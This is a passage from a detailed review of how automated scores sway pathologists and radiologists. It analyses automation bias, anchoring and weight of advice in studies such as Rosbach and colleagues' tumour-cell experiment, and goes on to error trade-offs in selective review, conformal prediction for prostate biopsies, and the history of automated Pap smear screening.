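Earlier estimates come from less realistic conditions. *Reducing the workload of medical diagnosis through artificial intelligence*, a review, cites reductions of 22% in diagnostic time, 21% in requests for immunostains and 39% in requests for second opinions when pathologists graded prostate biopsies with AI. *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry* criticises an experiment by Eloy and colleagues that also found fewer requests for stains. Four pathologists read the same slides without the software and then with it at least two weeks later. They knew that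 the original pathologists had ordered immunostains for every slide. In the first round they could also view those stains at no cost, which probably encouraged them to request stains. Anyone who remembered the results would have had less need to request them again in the second round.

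## How an automated score sways the people who use it

Once pathologists have seen an automated score, their own estimates are no longer independent of it. Automation bias means accepting wrong automated advice, and researchers often measure it by counting the correct judgments that people abandon after seeing the advice. Anchoring means shifting one's own estimate toward a displayed value, whether that value is right or wrong. Confirmation bias can add to both if people accept advice more readily when it matches what they already think.

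### Estimating tumour cells with an imperfect model

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured automation bias and anchoring in estimates of tumour cell percentage. They recruited 28 people: 25 pathologists, two residents and one non-physician member of pathology staff. More than half had over 15 years of experience. Each estimated the percentage in the same 20 image patches twice, first alone and then, two weeks later, with software.

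The researchers trained the software, a working tumour cell detector, on one collection of breast cancer images, then ran it on patches from that collection and two others, one of breast and one of bowel cancer. It was very accurate on about half of the patches and made substantial errors on the rest. Participants saw its percentage, an example of a tumour cell and of a non-tumour cell, and an overlay of coloured dots that they could switch on. For half of the patches in each round, a ten-second countdown ran on the screen, and the image blurred three quarters of the way through. Participants could still answer after the countdown ended.

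People's estimates were more accurate with the software. Their mean distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with time pressure. Participants always worked without the software in the first round, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted judgments, a participant switched to the software's side of that threshold. The software's estimate was on the correct side in 29 of these cases and the wrong side in 38. Those 38 cases are about 7% of the 560 judgments, an automation bias rate the group had first reported in a shorter paper, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024).

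The average error fell even though more of these switches did harm than good. This is possible because an estimate can move closer to the truth and still cross to the wrong side of a cut-off. Suppose a patch contains 22% tumour cells, a pathologist's first estimate is 14% and the software gives 38%. If the pathologist settles on 26%, the error falls from 8 points to 4, but the sample now wrongly appears to have enough tumour for sequencing.

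### How often people follow wrong advice

The 7% is a share of all assisted judgments, including many in which the software was right, so it does not measure how often pathologists follow wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues do not report in the paper how many of the software's values fell on the wrong side of 25%. If 4 of the 20 patches did, the software gave wrong advice in 112 judgments, and participants abandoned a correct estimate in 34% of them. If 8 did, the rate is 17%. The researchers published the participants' answers, so anyone can calculate the actual rate.

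How often a program appears to mislead pathologists depends on which readings are counted. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists read the same cases with and without a program called PulmoFoundation, four weeks apart. The program displayed a wrong diagnosis in 120 of their 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it in 93 of those. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong when working alone, so the program led pathologists to abandon a correct diagnosis in at most 12 readings.

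Those 12 cases are 0.2% of all assisted readings, but pathologists could abandon a correct diagnosis only if they had made one, which they had in at most 39 of the 120 cases. They abandoned at least 31% of those correct diagnoses. The 0.2% is low mostly because the program was rarely wrong, and it would rise if the same pathologists used a worse program.

Rosbach and colleagues cite a review by Goddard and colleagues that found rates of 6% to 11% across several medical specialties. The 7% falls within that range, but we can't conclude much from the similarity, because doctors who are equally easy to mislead will produce different rates if some of their systems make errors more often than others.

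Some of the 38 harmful switches may also have had nothing to do with the software. Pathologists often give a different answer when they reread a slide, and the experiment didn't measure how often because it had no second unaided round. Suppose a patch contains 20% tumour cells and a pathologist's repeat estimates typically vary by 8 points around that value. About 27% of the repeat estimates will then exceed 25%. If the software's value is also above 25%, each of those estimates counts as automation bias, even if the pathologist ignored the software. Some of the 29 helpful switches may have the same explanation.

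### Weight of advice

Counting switches across a cut-off misses most of the software's influence, because many estimates move without crossing it. Psychologists therefore calculate the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that a person moves:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

Suppose a pathologist first correctly estimates 20%, and the software gives 40%. If the pathologist's final estimate is 30%, the weight is (30 − 20)/(40 − 20), or 0.5. With a cut-off of 25%, this is both anchoring and automation bias. A final estimate of 24% would give a weight of 0.2, which is still anchoring, but the estimate would be on the correct side of the cut-off.

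The weight can be negative or greater than 1, and it has no value when the first estimate equals the advice. Rosbach and colleagues therefore also used a normalised version, which always lies between 0 and 1:

$$\text{normalised weight} = \frac{|\text{final} - \text{initial}|}{|\text{final} - \text{advice}| + |\text{final} - \text{initial}|}$$

For a first estimate of 20% and advice of 40%, the two measures compare as follows:

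| Final estimate | Weight of advice | Normalised weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (moves away from the advice) | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 35% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% (overshoots the advice) | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The normalised version doesn't distinguish a pathologist who overshoots the advice from one who stops short of it, and it gives a positive score to one who moves away from the advice. Ordinary variation between readings therefore raises the weight, even when the pathologist ignores the software. Such a pathologist gets a normalised weight of 0.2 if the second reading happens to be 24%, and 0.14 if it is 16%.

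The average normalised weight in the experiment was 0.51. The researchers' regression, which predicted each final estimate from the first estimate and the software's value, weighted the first estimate at 0.55 and the software's value at 0.44. By comparison, people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite.

Moving halfway toward the software's estimate is the best a person can do if the two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated. But people might move just as far when the advice is bad, so the researchers repeated the regression separately for cases in which the software was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate and cases in which it was further away. The software's weight was 0.74 when it was closer and 0.30 when it was further. They conclude that participants discounted poor advice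 but could not disregard it completely.

These regression weights probably overstate the software's influence. The pathologist's second estimate and the software's value both track the true percentage, so they will be related even if the pathologist never sees the software's value. Suppose true percentages typically vary by 25 points between patches, and the first estimate, the second estimate and the software are each typically off by 15 points, with unrelated errors. The regression would then give the software a weight of about 0.42 even though it had no influence. This spurious weight should be smaller in practice, because pathologists tend to repeat their errors. The split by quality of advice has a similar problem, since a second look tends to correct a bad first estimate and confirm a good one.

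The software very likely influenced the participants, since rereading alone would probably not make their estimates more accurate. But the size of its influence is uncertain. A control group that estimated twice without software would have shown how much of the change was ordinary variation.

### Time pressure, experience and confidence

Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent. There were 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it. In these cases, final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe. The evidence for this is weak, because with only 19 cases in each group and such widely scattered errors, chance alone would often produce a gap of 8 points.

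There is better evidence that people relied on the software somewhat more when they had to hurry. The average normalised weight rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference. However, a ten-second countdown is unlike the usual pressure in a laboratory, which comes from the number of cases waiting.

More experienced participants relied on the software less. The normalised weight fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience (under 5 years, 5 to 10, 10 to 15, and over 15), or by 0.18 from the lowest group to the highest, though the lowest group had only two participants. Lower reliance is not always better, and Rosbach and colleagues note that experienced pathologists may underuse accurate advice.

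Participants who were more confident about a patch when working alone later relied on the software slightly less for that patch. But the more confident they were in an assisted estimate, the more they had relied on the software. Average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale when they had the software. It is unclear whether confidence led to reliance or the reverse, since people may feel confident simply because their answer agrees with the software's. Either way, a pathologist's confidence in an assisted score is poor evidence that they checked it independently.

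### When the software repeats the pathologist's mistake

A pathologist who is already wrong may become more certain if the software makes a similar error. Suppose a sample has 18% tumour cells, the pathologist estimates 30% and the software gives 33%. The agreement looks like confirmation, but both estimates are too high. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) examined this kind of confirmation bias. The participants and procedure match those of the tumour cell experiment, so the paper appears to be another analysis of the same 560 judgments, not an independent study.

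The researchers looked at cases in which both the first and the final estimate were more than 5 points off. In 78 of these, the software's value was within 15 points of the first estimate and wrong in the same direction. In another 139, it was more than 15 points away. The software's weight in the final estimate was 0.60 when it supported the first estimate and 0.43 when it did not. Participants were also more confident when the software supported them, rating their confidence 3.87 out of 5 compared with 3.24.

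Rosbach and colleagues regard this as proof of confirmation bias, but the difference in weights is uncertain. The 0.60 has a standard error of 0.17, so the gap between 0.60 and 0.43 is no larger than expected from chance. It is also hard to tell which of two close numbers a final estimate followed. The association with confidence is easier to interpret, although participants may also have been more confident because those patches looked easier.

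The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, but the association they used to measure it weakened slightly. They suggest that hurried people may follow the software whether or not it agrees with them, which would fit the rise in reliance under the countdown. However, the weakening was small enough that it could be due to chance.

### Right and wrong advice in other diagnoses

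Overall accuracy can hide the effect of wrong advice. Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, asked 11 pathologists to distinguish two types of liver cancer, hepatocellular carcinoma and cholangiocarcinoma, on 80 slides. The distinction can decide whether a patient is eligible for a liver transplant. Each pathologist read every slide once with an assistant and once without it, at least two weeks apart. They uploaded a cropped patch of tumour to the assistant, which returned a probability for each cancer type and a heatmap.

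Pathologists' average accuracy was 89.8% without the assistant and 91.4% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. But the odds of a correct diagnosis were 4.3 times as high with the assistant as without it when its advice was right, and a quarter as high when its advice was wrong. For a case that a pathologist working alone would get right 90% of the time, these ratios imply 97% accuracy with correct advice and 69% with wrong advice. The effect held at every level of experience.

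Kiani and colleagues also report a significant improvement among nine of the pathologists, but this excludes two whose experience did not fit the study's categories. Those two were the most accurate group without the assistant, and their correct diagnoses fell from 155 to 149 out of 160 when they used it. The result for all 11 pathologists is therefore safer to rely on.

User-directed analysis may have added to the harm in this study. The model analysed only the patches that pathologists uploaded, so a pathologist misled by an unusual area could upload that area. The model's advice would then seem to confirm the pathologist's reading, although both were based on the same unrepresentative piece of tumour.

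Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, tested a weakly supervised model that uses the attention method described earlier on biopsies of the larynx. Eight pathologists graded 115 slides as normal, low-grade or high-grade dysplasia (both precancerous), or invasive cancer. The model displayed a grade, a confidence score and a heatmap.

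Eight pathologists read the 115 slides, 39 of which showed cancer, both with and without the model. They missed the cancer in 54 of 312 readings without the model and in 35 of 312 with it. The model misjudged 6 of the 39 cancers, and pathologists using it misdiagnosed those slides in 19 of 48 readings. In 5 of those 19, they had recognised the cancer when working alone. The model therefore prevented many more missed cancers than it appears to have caused.

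The kind of error also differed between the four pathologists, though this is based on only a few readings. When the model called a cancer high-grade dysplasia, one head and neck specialist agreed. Another specialist rejected a prediction of low-grade dysplasia but still chose high-grade. A newly certified pathologist and a non-specialist followed predictions of low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue. These errors are more dangerous because the patient might not be treated.

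Studies that report only an overall result can't show this pattern. In *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists*, 14 observers graded 160 prostate biopsies. Their quadratically weighted kappa with an expert reference rose from 0.799 without software to 0.872 with it. As a group, they did better with the software than it did alone, which suggests that they corrected some of its errors, but the comparison does not show how often they accepted its other errors. A review, *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management*, cites a small study by Meyer in which pathologists were willing to trust the software regardless of its accuracy.

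None of these experiments tested HER2 or PD-L1 scoring. PD-L1 scoring resembles the tumour cell task because pathologists estimate a percentage by eye and compare it with a cut-off, so anchoring is likely there too. HER2 grades are coarser, which makes small shifts less likely, but a pathologist who hesitates between 1+ and 2+ could still choose the grade the software displays.

### Good advice that pathologists reject

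Pathologists also make errors by rejecting correct advice. In the larynx study, they called 15 cases high-grade dysplasia after the model had correctly identified cancer, with high confidence in 12 of them. Another 19 missed cancers followed wrong advice. (The two counts cover 34 of the 35 missed cancers.) In the 15 cases, the pathologists may simply have disagreed with the reference panel about where dysplasia ends and cancer begins.

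In the *iSight* study, pathologists remained less accurate than the model after seeing its answers. Similarly, in the Galen Second Read study, users did not correct most of the cancers they had missed.

Evidence from outside pathology suggests that expertise can make doctors more likely to abandon a correct answer. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* describes doctors judging images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct suggestion from the software and made a wrong diagnosis. Experts were more likely than non-experts to change a correct first answer to a wrong one, even though the software agreed with the first answer. Automation bias can't explain these changes, so experiments also need to measure how often answers change when doctors reread images without the software.

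Training pathologists simply to be more sceptical would therefore also lead them to reject some correct advice. Suppose software gives correct advice in 95 of 100 cases, and pathologists working alone would make 10 errors in those 95. Following the advice would prevent all 10. If greater scepticism led them to reject the advice in half of those 10 cases, they would make 5 avoidable errors, while resisting all 5 pieces of wrong advice would prevent at most 5.

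### Evidence borrowed from radiology

Radiologists have taken part in stricter tests, in which researchers deliberately supplied wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The supposed AI was right for the first 10, so the readers had reason to trust it. It was then wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. These were the shares of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly:

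| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These effects are much larger than the 7% in the tumour cell experiment, partly because the table counts only cases with wrong suggestions. The task also differed, and the fake system was wrong more often than a laboratory would tolerate. But users of an accurate tool would see a long run of correct answers before an error, which may make that error harder to notice.

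Other experiments found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreting X-ray images first answered alone, then saw a heatmap and the software's decision. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the software was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, the drop was 9.6 points.

People sometimes defer less to software than to colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers reviewed a first opinion from either a person or an AI. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly identified. Despite the readers' extra vigilance, final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8% compared with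 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

### Clinicians who see only the number

The oncologist who chooses the treatment usually receives the score without the slide or the software's overlay. Suppose a pathologist working alone would have reported a PD-L1 score of 44%, but sees 60% from the software and settles on 52%. The oncologist sees only the 52%, which is above the 50% cut-off, and can't tell that the software's score raised it. The pathologist's signature may also lead the oncologist to assume the reading was independent.

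The closest evidence comes from a study of general practitioners by Pálfi and colleagues, cited by Rosbach and colleagues. The doctors estimated patients' risk of cancer and then saw an algorithm's estimate, and their average weight of advice was 0.54. They could base their own estimates on clinical information about the patient, but an oncologist who has only a PD-L1 percentage has nothing comparable to start from. The oncologist will probably accept the number unless it conflicts with the rest of the patient's record. Neither this study nor the pathology experiments above, in which participants always saw the tissue, tested that situation.

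### Loss of skill

Pathologists who stop estimating scores themselves may become less able to recognise a wrong one. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* raises this concern and recommends monitoring how laboratories use the tools, much as regulators monitor new drugs after approval. The concern is plausible, but the reader studies above can't confirm it because they compare a few sessions with and without software, and a loss of skill would develop over months or years. A laboratory could measure this loss by testing its pathologists on a fixed set of slides without software before it adopts a tool and every six months afterwards, and comparing their results with those of pathologists who don't use the tool.

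People might also learn a tool's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants who had just learned a simple task classified simulated tissue samples by their proportions of dark and light cells. A fictitious AI gave correct advice for 50 of 60 samples but was always wrong for those with 40% dark and 60% light cells. The paper concludes that people adopt such errors. Novices doing a made-up task are a poor guide to experienced pathologists, but they may resemble trainees who learn to grade with software from the start. If the software repeatedly gives the same wrong grade for one kind of tissue, these trainees have no earlier grading habits to compare it with.

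### Possible countermeasures

One precaution is to have pathologists record their own estimate before they see the score. Rosbach's participants recorded theirs two weeks before, so the experiment doesn't show whether an estimate made a minute before would protect them. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a more direct test in radiology, which also used deliberately wrong advice. Radiologists who saw the advice first followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they read the image first, they switched from a correct reading to the wrong advice in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

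The small difference could easily be chance, so recording an estimate first offered little or no protection. The comparison may even overstate the protection, because the 65 cases probably include some that the radiologists would have got wrong anyway, while the 61 include only correct readings that they gave up. Recording a first estimate is still useful for monitoring. A laboratory that keeps the pathologist's first estimate, the software's score and the final score can calculate the weight of advice in routine work and notice if pathologists start to accept every score.

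Displaying the software's uncertainty has had mixed results. In the larynx study, the model misjudged six cancers and labelled all six predictions low confidence. The less experienced pathologists still followed some of them. Pathologists also rejected 12 correct cancer predictions labelled high confidence. But when the model twice mistook high-grade dysplasia for cancer, both times with high confidence, the pathologists corrected the errors. The study had no group that saw the predictions without the confidence score, so it can't show whether the score helped.

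A general warning may do even less. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. A laboratory could instead require action when confidence is low, for example a second reading. This rule would have sent all six misjudged larynx cancers to another pathologist. The added work would depend on how many correct predictions also have low confidence.

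Overlays could help by showing why a score is wrong. In the radiology experiment, explanations reduced both the 36.1% and the 33.9%, according to AuntMinnieEurope. But Rosbach's participants could turn on an overlay of the detected cells, and 38 harmful switches still occurred. Kiani's pathologists saw a heatmap, and wrong advice still made them much less accurate. Neither of the last two experiments had a group without the display, so it is unclear whether the display reduced the errors or added to them. Rosbach and colleagues suspect that the example cells on their screen may have increased trust in the software.

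Training pathologists on a model's known failures makes sense, but there is little direct evidence that it works. The six misjudged larynx cancers had features that a pathologist can learn to recognise, such as crushed tissue, slices cut at an angle, or cancer beneath a normal surface. A short course could show pathologists these slides next to the model's wrong predictions so that they learn when to doubt it. This should do less harm than general scepticism because they could still trust the model elsewhere. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues recommend training in the use of confidence scores, and Rosbach and colleagues suggest "cognitive forcing", techniques that make people reason deliberately before they accept an answer, but neither group tested its proposal.

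### Scores that pathologists cannot check

None of these studies compared reliance on scores that pathologists can check with reliance on scores they can't. In all the pathology experiments, the pathologist could look at the tissue and form an opinion, so the results may understate reliance on scores that can't be checked this way, such as a relapse risk or a TROP2 ratio. Rosbach and colleagues mention earlier research suggesting that automation bias may depend partly on how hard the output is to verify, which is consistent with this possibility.

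Pathologists might instead distrust a relapse risk because they can't see where it comes from, and rely more on grade and stage. The weight of 0.54 among general practitioners is close to the 0.51 for tumour cell percentage, but the studies differ too much in participants, tasks and methods to draw a conclusion from the similarity.

Researchers could directly compare how two kinds of score sway pathologists. They could give the same pathologists a tumour cell percentage and a ten-year relapse risk for each tumour, and make both scores wrong equally often and by comparable amounts. The pathologists would estimate each value twice without software, to measure ordinary variation, and then once with the score displayed. They could base their own relapse estimates on grade and stage. The researchers could check the percentages against a cell count, but they could check the risks only for groups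 of patients, using old cases with known outcomes.

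## Releasing scores without review of every case

A pathologist who reviews an automated score may correct an error or introduce one. If a laboratory's reviewers introduce more errors than they correct, the laboratory would make fewer errors by releasing the scores without review. Which they do more often depends on how often the software is wrong and how well reviewers can tell when it is.

### When review lowers the error rate

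Suppose the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases. Reviewers correct a share *d* of the wrong results and spoil a share *f* of the right ones. The errors that remain are the wrong results they let through and the right results they spoiled:

$$\text{final error} = e(1-d) + (1-e)f$$

In a hypothetical example, software with a 5% error rate makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases. Careful reviewers who correct 60% of the wrong scores and wrongly change 1% of the correct ones leave 200 errors and add 95, for a final error rate of 2.95%. Hasty reviewers who correct 30% and wrongly change 3% leave 350 errors and add 285, for a final error rate of 6.35%, which is higher than the software's 5% without review.

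Review lowers the error rate if the corrections, *ed*, outnumber the spoiled results, (1 − *e*)*f*. Solving for *e* gives the break-even point:

$$ed > (1-e)f \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad e > \frac{f}{d+f}$$

The careful reviewers help if the software is wrong in more than 1.6% of cases, and the hasty ones only if it is wrong in more than 9.1%. Improving the software can therefore make a previously useful review harmful. If the software's error rate fell from 5% to 1%, the careful reviewers would raise it to 1.39%, because they would have few errors left to correct and many more correct results to change by mistake.

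The larynx study by Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues provides rough measured values for slides that contain cancer. The model alone missed 6 cancers (15.4%). The pathologists recognised the cancer in 29 of 48 readings with wrong advice (*d* = 60%) and missed it in 16 of 264 with right advice (*f* = 6.1%), which lowered the miss rate to 11.2%. With these values, the break-even point is a model miss rate of about 9%. If a better model had missed only 5% of cancers and the pathologists had behaved the same way, their review would have raised the miss rate. However, the estimate of *d* rests on only six misjudged slides, and pathologists might override a better model less often.

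The formula weights all errors equally, but a missed cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm that an extra stain can rule out. If each correction prevents ten times as much harm as a spoiled result causes, the break-even point for the hasty reviewers falls from 9.1% to 1%.

*d* is lower for scores that nobody can check on the slide. A pathologist who can't tell a wrong relapse risk from a right one will change both about equally often. If *d* equals *f*, the break-even point is 50%, so changing scores helps only if the software is wrong more often than right. This assumes that every change to a wrong score makes it right; otherwise, the break-even point is higher. Reviewers can still reduce errors by rejecting faulty samples. If a tenth of the errors come from such samples, and reviewers reject all of them without changing any other score, the error rate falls from 5% to 4.5%.

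### Reading only the doubtful cases

In selective review, a laboratory releases scores without review when the software is confident and sends the other cases to a pathologist. This concentrates the errors in the reviewed cases, where the pathologist is more likely to correct more scores than they make wrong.

Suppose the software makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and 40 of them are among the 200 cases in which it is least confident. These are the errors left after each kind of review:

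| | No review | Review of all 1,000 | Review of the 200 doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewers | 50 | 29.5 | 27.6 |
| Hasty reviewers | 50 | 63.5 | 42.8 |

Selective review does slightly better than full review even with careful reviewers. The 800 confident cases contain 10 errors, a rate of 1.25%, which is below the careful reviewers' break-even point. If they reviewed those cases too, they would correct 6 errors but make about 8 correct results wrong.

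The gain depends on whether the software's confidence is related to its accuracy. If the 50 errors were spread evenly across all cases, 40 would be among the released cases, and selective review by careful readers would leave about 46 errors. The referred cases are also likely to be hard for people, so *d* may be lower for them than for an unselected set.

The simplest way to select cases for review is to set thresholds. A cancer detector usually outputs a probability, and the laboratory might release slides below 2% as benign, release those above 98% as cancer and have a pathologist read the rest. However, a neural network's probabilities can be badly wrong. Cancer may be present in only 90% of the slides to which it assigns a 98% probability. Developers therefore need to set the thresholds using slides with known diagnoses.

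### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction turns this calibration into a procedure with a stated error rate. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, applied it to a supervised model that detects and grades cancer in prostate biopsies. The version they used works as follows:

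1. Developers set aside slides with known answers that they did not use to train the model. This is the calibration set.
2. For each calibration slide, they calculate how badly the correct answer fitted the model's output. A common measure is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.
3. For a new slide, the program tries each possible answer in turn and calculates the same measure.
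4. It then works out what share of the calibration slides had a more extreme value. This share is the answer's *p*-value.
5. The program keeps every answer whose *p*-value exceeds the error rate that the laboratory tolerates.
6. If exactly one answer remains, the laboratory can release it. If several remain, or none, a pathologist reads the slide.

Suppose the model gives a new slide a 90% probability of being benign and a 10% probability of being cancerous. The misfit is 0.1 for "benign" and 0.9 for "cancer". If 80 of 1,000 calibration slides had a misfit above 0.1 and 4 had a misfit above 0.9, the *p*-value is 8% for "benign" and 0.4% for "cancer". A laboratory that tolerates 5% errors keeps only "benign" and can release the slide. A laboratory that tolerates only 0.1% has to keep both answers and send the slide to a pathologist.

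If new slides come from the same source as the calibration slides, the correct answer will be missing from the remaining set no more often than the tolerated rate. This guarantee holds on average across all slides, so the correct answer can be missing more often than that for cancers and less often for benign tissue. A variant called Mondrian conformal prediction prevents this by calibrating each group separately.

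Very low tolerances need a large calibration set. Olsson and colleagues had 837 calibration biopsies, so each one made up 0.12% of the set. At a tolerance of 0.1%, the program can rule out an answer only if no calibration biopsy had a more extreme misfit. The strictest setting therefore depends on the few oddest biopsies.

### Error and referral rates on prostate biopsies

Olsson and colleagues tested the model on 794 biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners as its training data, and on 179 biopsies chosen for rare tissue patterns, such as benign glands that resemble cancer. They set the tolerance at 0.1%. The last column below leaves out the referred biopsies:

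| Biopsies | Errors without referral | Errors with referral | Referred to a pathologist | Errors among released results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same laboratory and scanners (794) | 14 (2%) | 1 (0.1%) | 175 (22%) | 1 of 619 (0.2%) |
| Rare tissue patterns (179) | 44 (25%) | 3 (2%) | 143 (80%) | 3 of 36 (8%) |

The method worked well on ordinary biopsies. On the rare patterns, it correctly referred most of the slides, but the 2% error rate understates how often a released result would be wrong, because the denominator includes 143 slides on which the software gave no answer. Of the 36 results that a laboratory would have released, three were wrong. Two of those errors involved Cowper's glands, which are normal glands that the software misclassified as cancer.

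Olsson and colleagues compare the 0.1% with an error rate of 2% reported for pathologists, but only the pathologists' rate includes hard cases. A fairer figure would add the errors that pathologists make on the referred biopsies. Presumably 13 of the software's 14 errors were among those 175. The careful reviewers from the earlier example would leave about 5 of the 13 uncorrected and make between one and two correct results wrong. With the software's one remaining error, the total would be about 8 errors in 794 biopsies, or 1%. Reviewing all 794 would leave about 13, or 1.7%. Selective review still leaves fewer errors, but its advantage is much smaller than the 0.1% suggests.

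Grades were much harder to release. With an error tolerance of 20%, the software gave a single correct grade for 37% of the 354 cancers and more than one possible grade for 43%. It excluded the correct grade in 62 cancers, so up to a third of the single-grade results were wrong. This share can exceed 20% because the tolerance applies to all the cancers, including those with several possible grades, which count as correct if any of the grades is right.

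Disagreement among pathologists about grades is part of the difficulty. On 87 biopsies that 23 specialists had each graded, the software's sets of possible grades covered 83% of the specialists' individual votes at the same tolerance. When specialists disagree about a biopsy, a set of two neighbouring grades may describe it more accurately than a single grade, but someone must choose between the two before a laboratory can use the result to decide treatment.

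This also limits what a laboratory could release after detection. A biopsy that the software confidently calls cancer still needs a grade, so a pathologist will read it. Only the 316 biopsies called benign, including one missed cancer, could go unread, which reduces the share of unread biopsies from 78% to 40%.

### Images from a new scanner

The guarantee fails when new slides differ from the calibration slides. Olsson and colleagues trained the model only on images from Aperio scanners, then tested it on 449 slides scanned on both an Aperio and a Hamamatsu machine. On the Hamamatsu images, the error rate exceeded the tolerated rate at every setting. The tissue and stain were identical, so only the scanner can explain the failure.

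The guarantee also failed on a set of 330 slides from another Swedish laboratory and a set of 1,220 from a hospital in Stavanger, Norway. Both sites used different scanners from those used for the training data. Different pathologists had also graded the Stavanger slides, so some of the apparent errors there may reflect differences in how pathologists read the same tissue.

A laboratory that adopts such a tool therefore has to recalibrate the thresholds on its own slides rather than use the developer's, and pathologists must first label several hundred of those slides. Olsson and colleagues had not tested the system prospectively (on new cases as they arrived), and they describe their conformal method as a simple one that others could improve.

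### A machine that cleared cervical smears

Laboratories have released slides without human review before in cytology, which examines loose cells, but not in histology, which examines tissue. In a Pap smear, a screener looks for abnormal cells from the cervix, and most slides are normal. The American company NeoPath built AutoPap, a machine that scanned these slides and ranked them by how likely they were to be abnormal.

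The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved AutoPap in stages. It first approved the machine in September 1995, only for rechecking slides that people had already screened, according to its *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record. NeoPath then applied to have it screen slides first. In September 1996 an advisory panel recommended against this and asked for prospective studies comparing the machine with ordinary screening, according to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*. The company returned with data from about 31,500 slides, according to Citeline's *In Brief*. At a second meeting the panel voted 8 to 0 for approval with conditions, according to The Gray Sheet's *NEOPATH AUTOPAP AUTOMATED PAP SMEAR ANALYZER RECOMMENDED FOR PRIMARY SCREENING*.

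The FDA approved the new use on 5 May 1998. beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, a copy of the approval record, sets out the terms:

- The machine could mark up to 25% of successfully processed slides as needing no further review.
- It also had to select at least 15% of successfully processed slides for a second manual review.
- Laboratories could not use it on slides that they had designated "high risk".
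- Only conventional smears qualified, and trained staff had to run the machine under a qualified supervisor.

For every 1,000 slides, these terms allow 250 to go unread. People read the other 750 and reread at least 150, making at least 900 readings in total, so the approval did more to shift human effort towards suspicious slides than to reduce it. A later supplement, which PubAnnotation reproduces, extended the same limits to one type of liquid-based slide, in which cells are suspended in fluid before being spread.

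Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reports that in a prospective study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, AutoPap reduced both missed disease and false alarms compared with practice at the time. The difference between this count and 31,500 may come from excluded slides. The study compared the whole AutoPap process, including the second reviews, with ordinary screening, so its result doesn't show how much disease was on the slides that nobody read.

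Whether the system successfully processed a specimen also matters. In *Primary screening for cervical cancer precursors*, AutoPap could not process 977 of 9,665 specimens (about 10%), and 12 of those were abnormal. A laboratory that treated a failed scan as a negative result would have missed those 12.

### What the unread smears contained

*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), a large British trial, studied samples from 72,837 women in Greater Manchester. Staff read 48,271 of the samples both manually and with the help of one of two automated systems, and doctors acted on the worse result. One system, BD's FocalPoint, a successor to AutoPap, could mark slides as needing "no further review". Staff also read those slides manually, which let the researchers count the disease that would have gone undetected if staff had relied on FocalPoint alone.

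FocalPoint marked 22% of slides for no further review. These contained 3.1% of the detected cases of CIN2+ (moderate or worse precancerous change, or cancer), about one seventh as many as a random 22% of slides would have contained. About 1.5% of the women had CIN2+, so around 5 cases would be expected among 2,200 such slides. The true number could be higher, because the count excludes disease that both methods missed.

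Reading slides with automated help caused more problems. The systems selected microscope fields for the screener to examine, and this assisted reading was 8% less sensitive for CIN2+ than manual reading. In most of the missed cases, the screeners overlooked abnormal cells in the fields the systems had selected. Screeners could read 60% to 80% more slides a day this way, but found it more monotonous.

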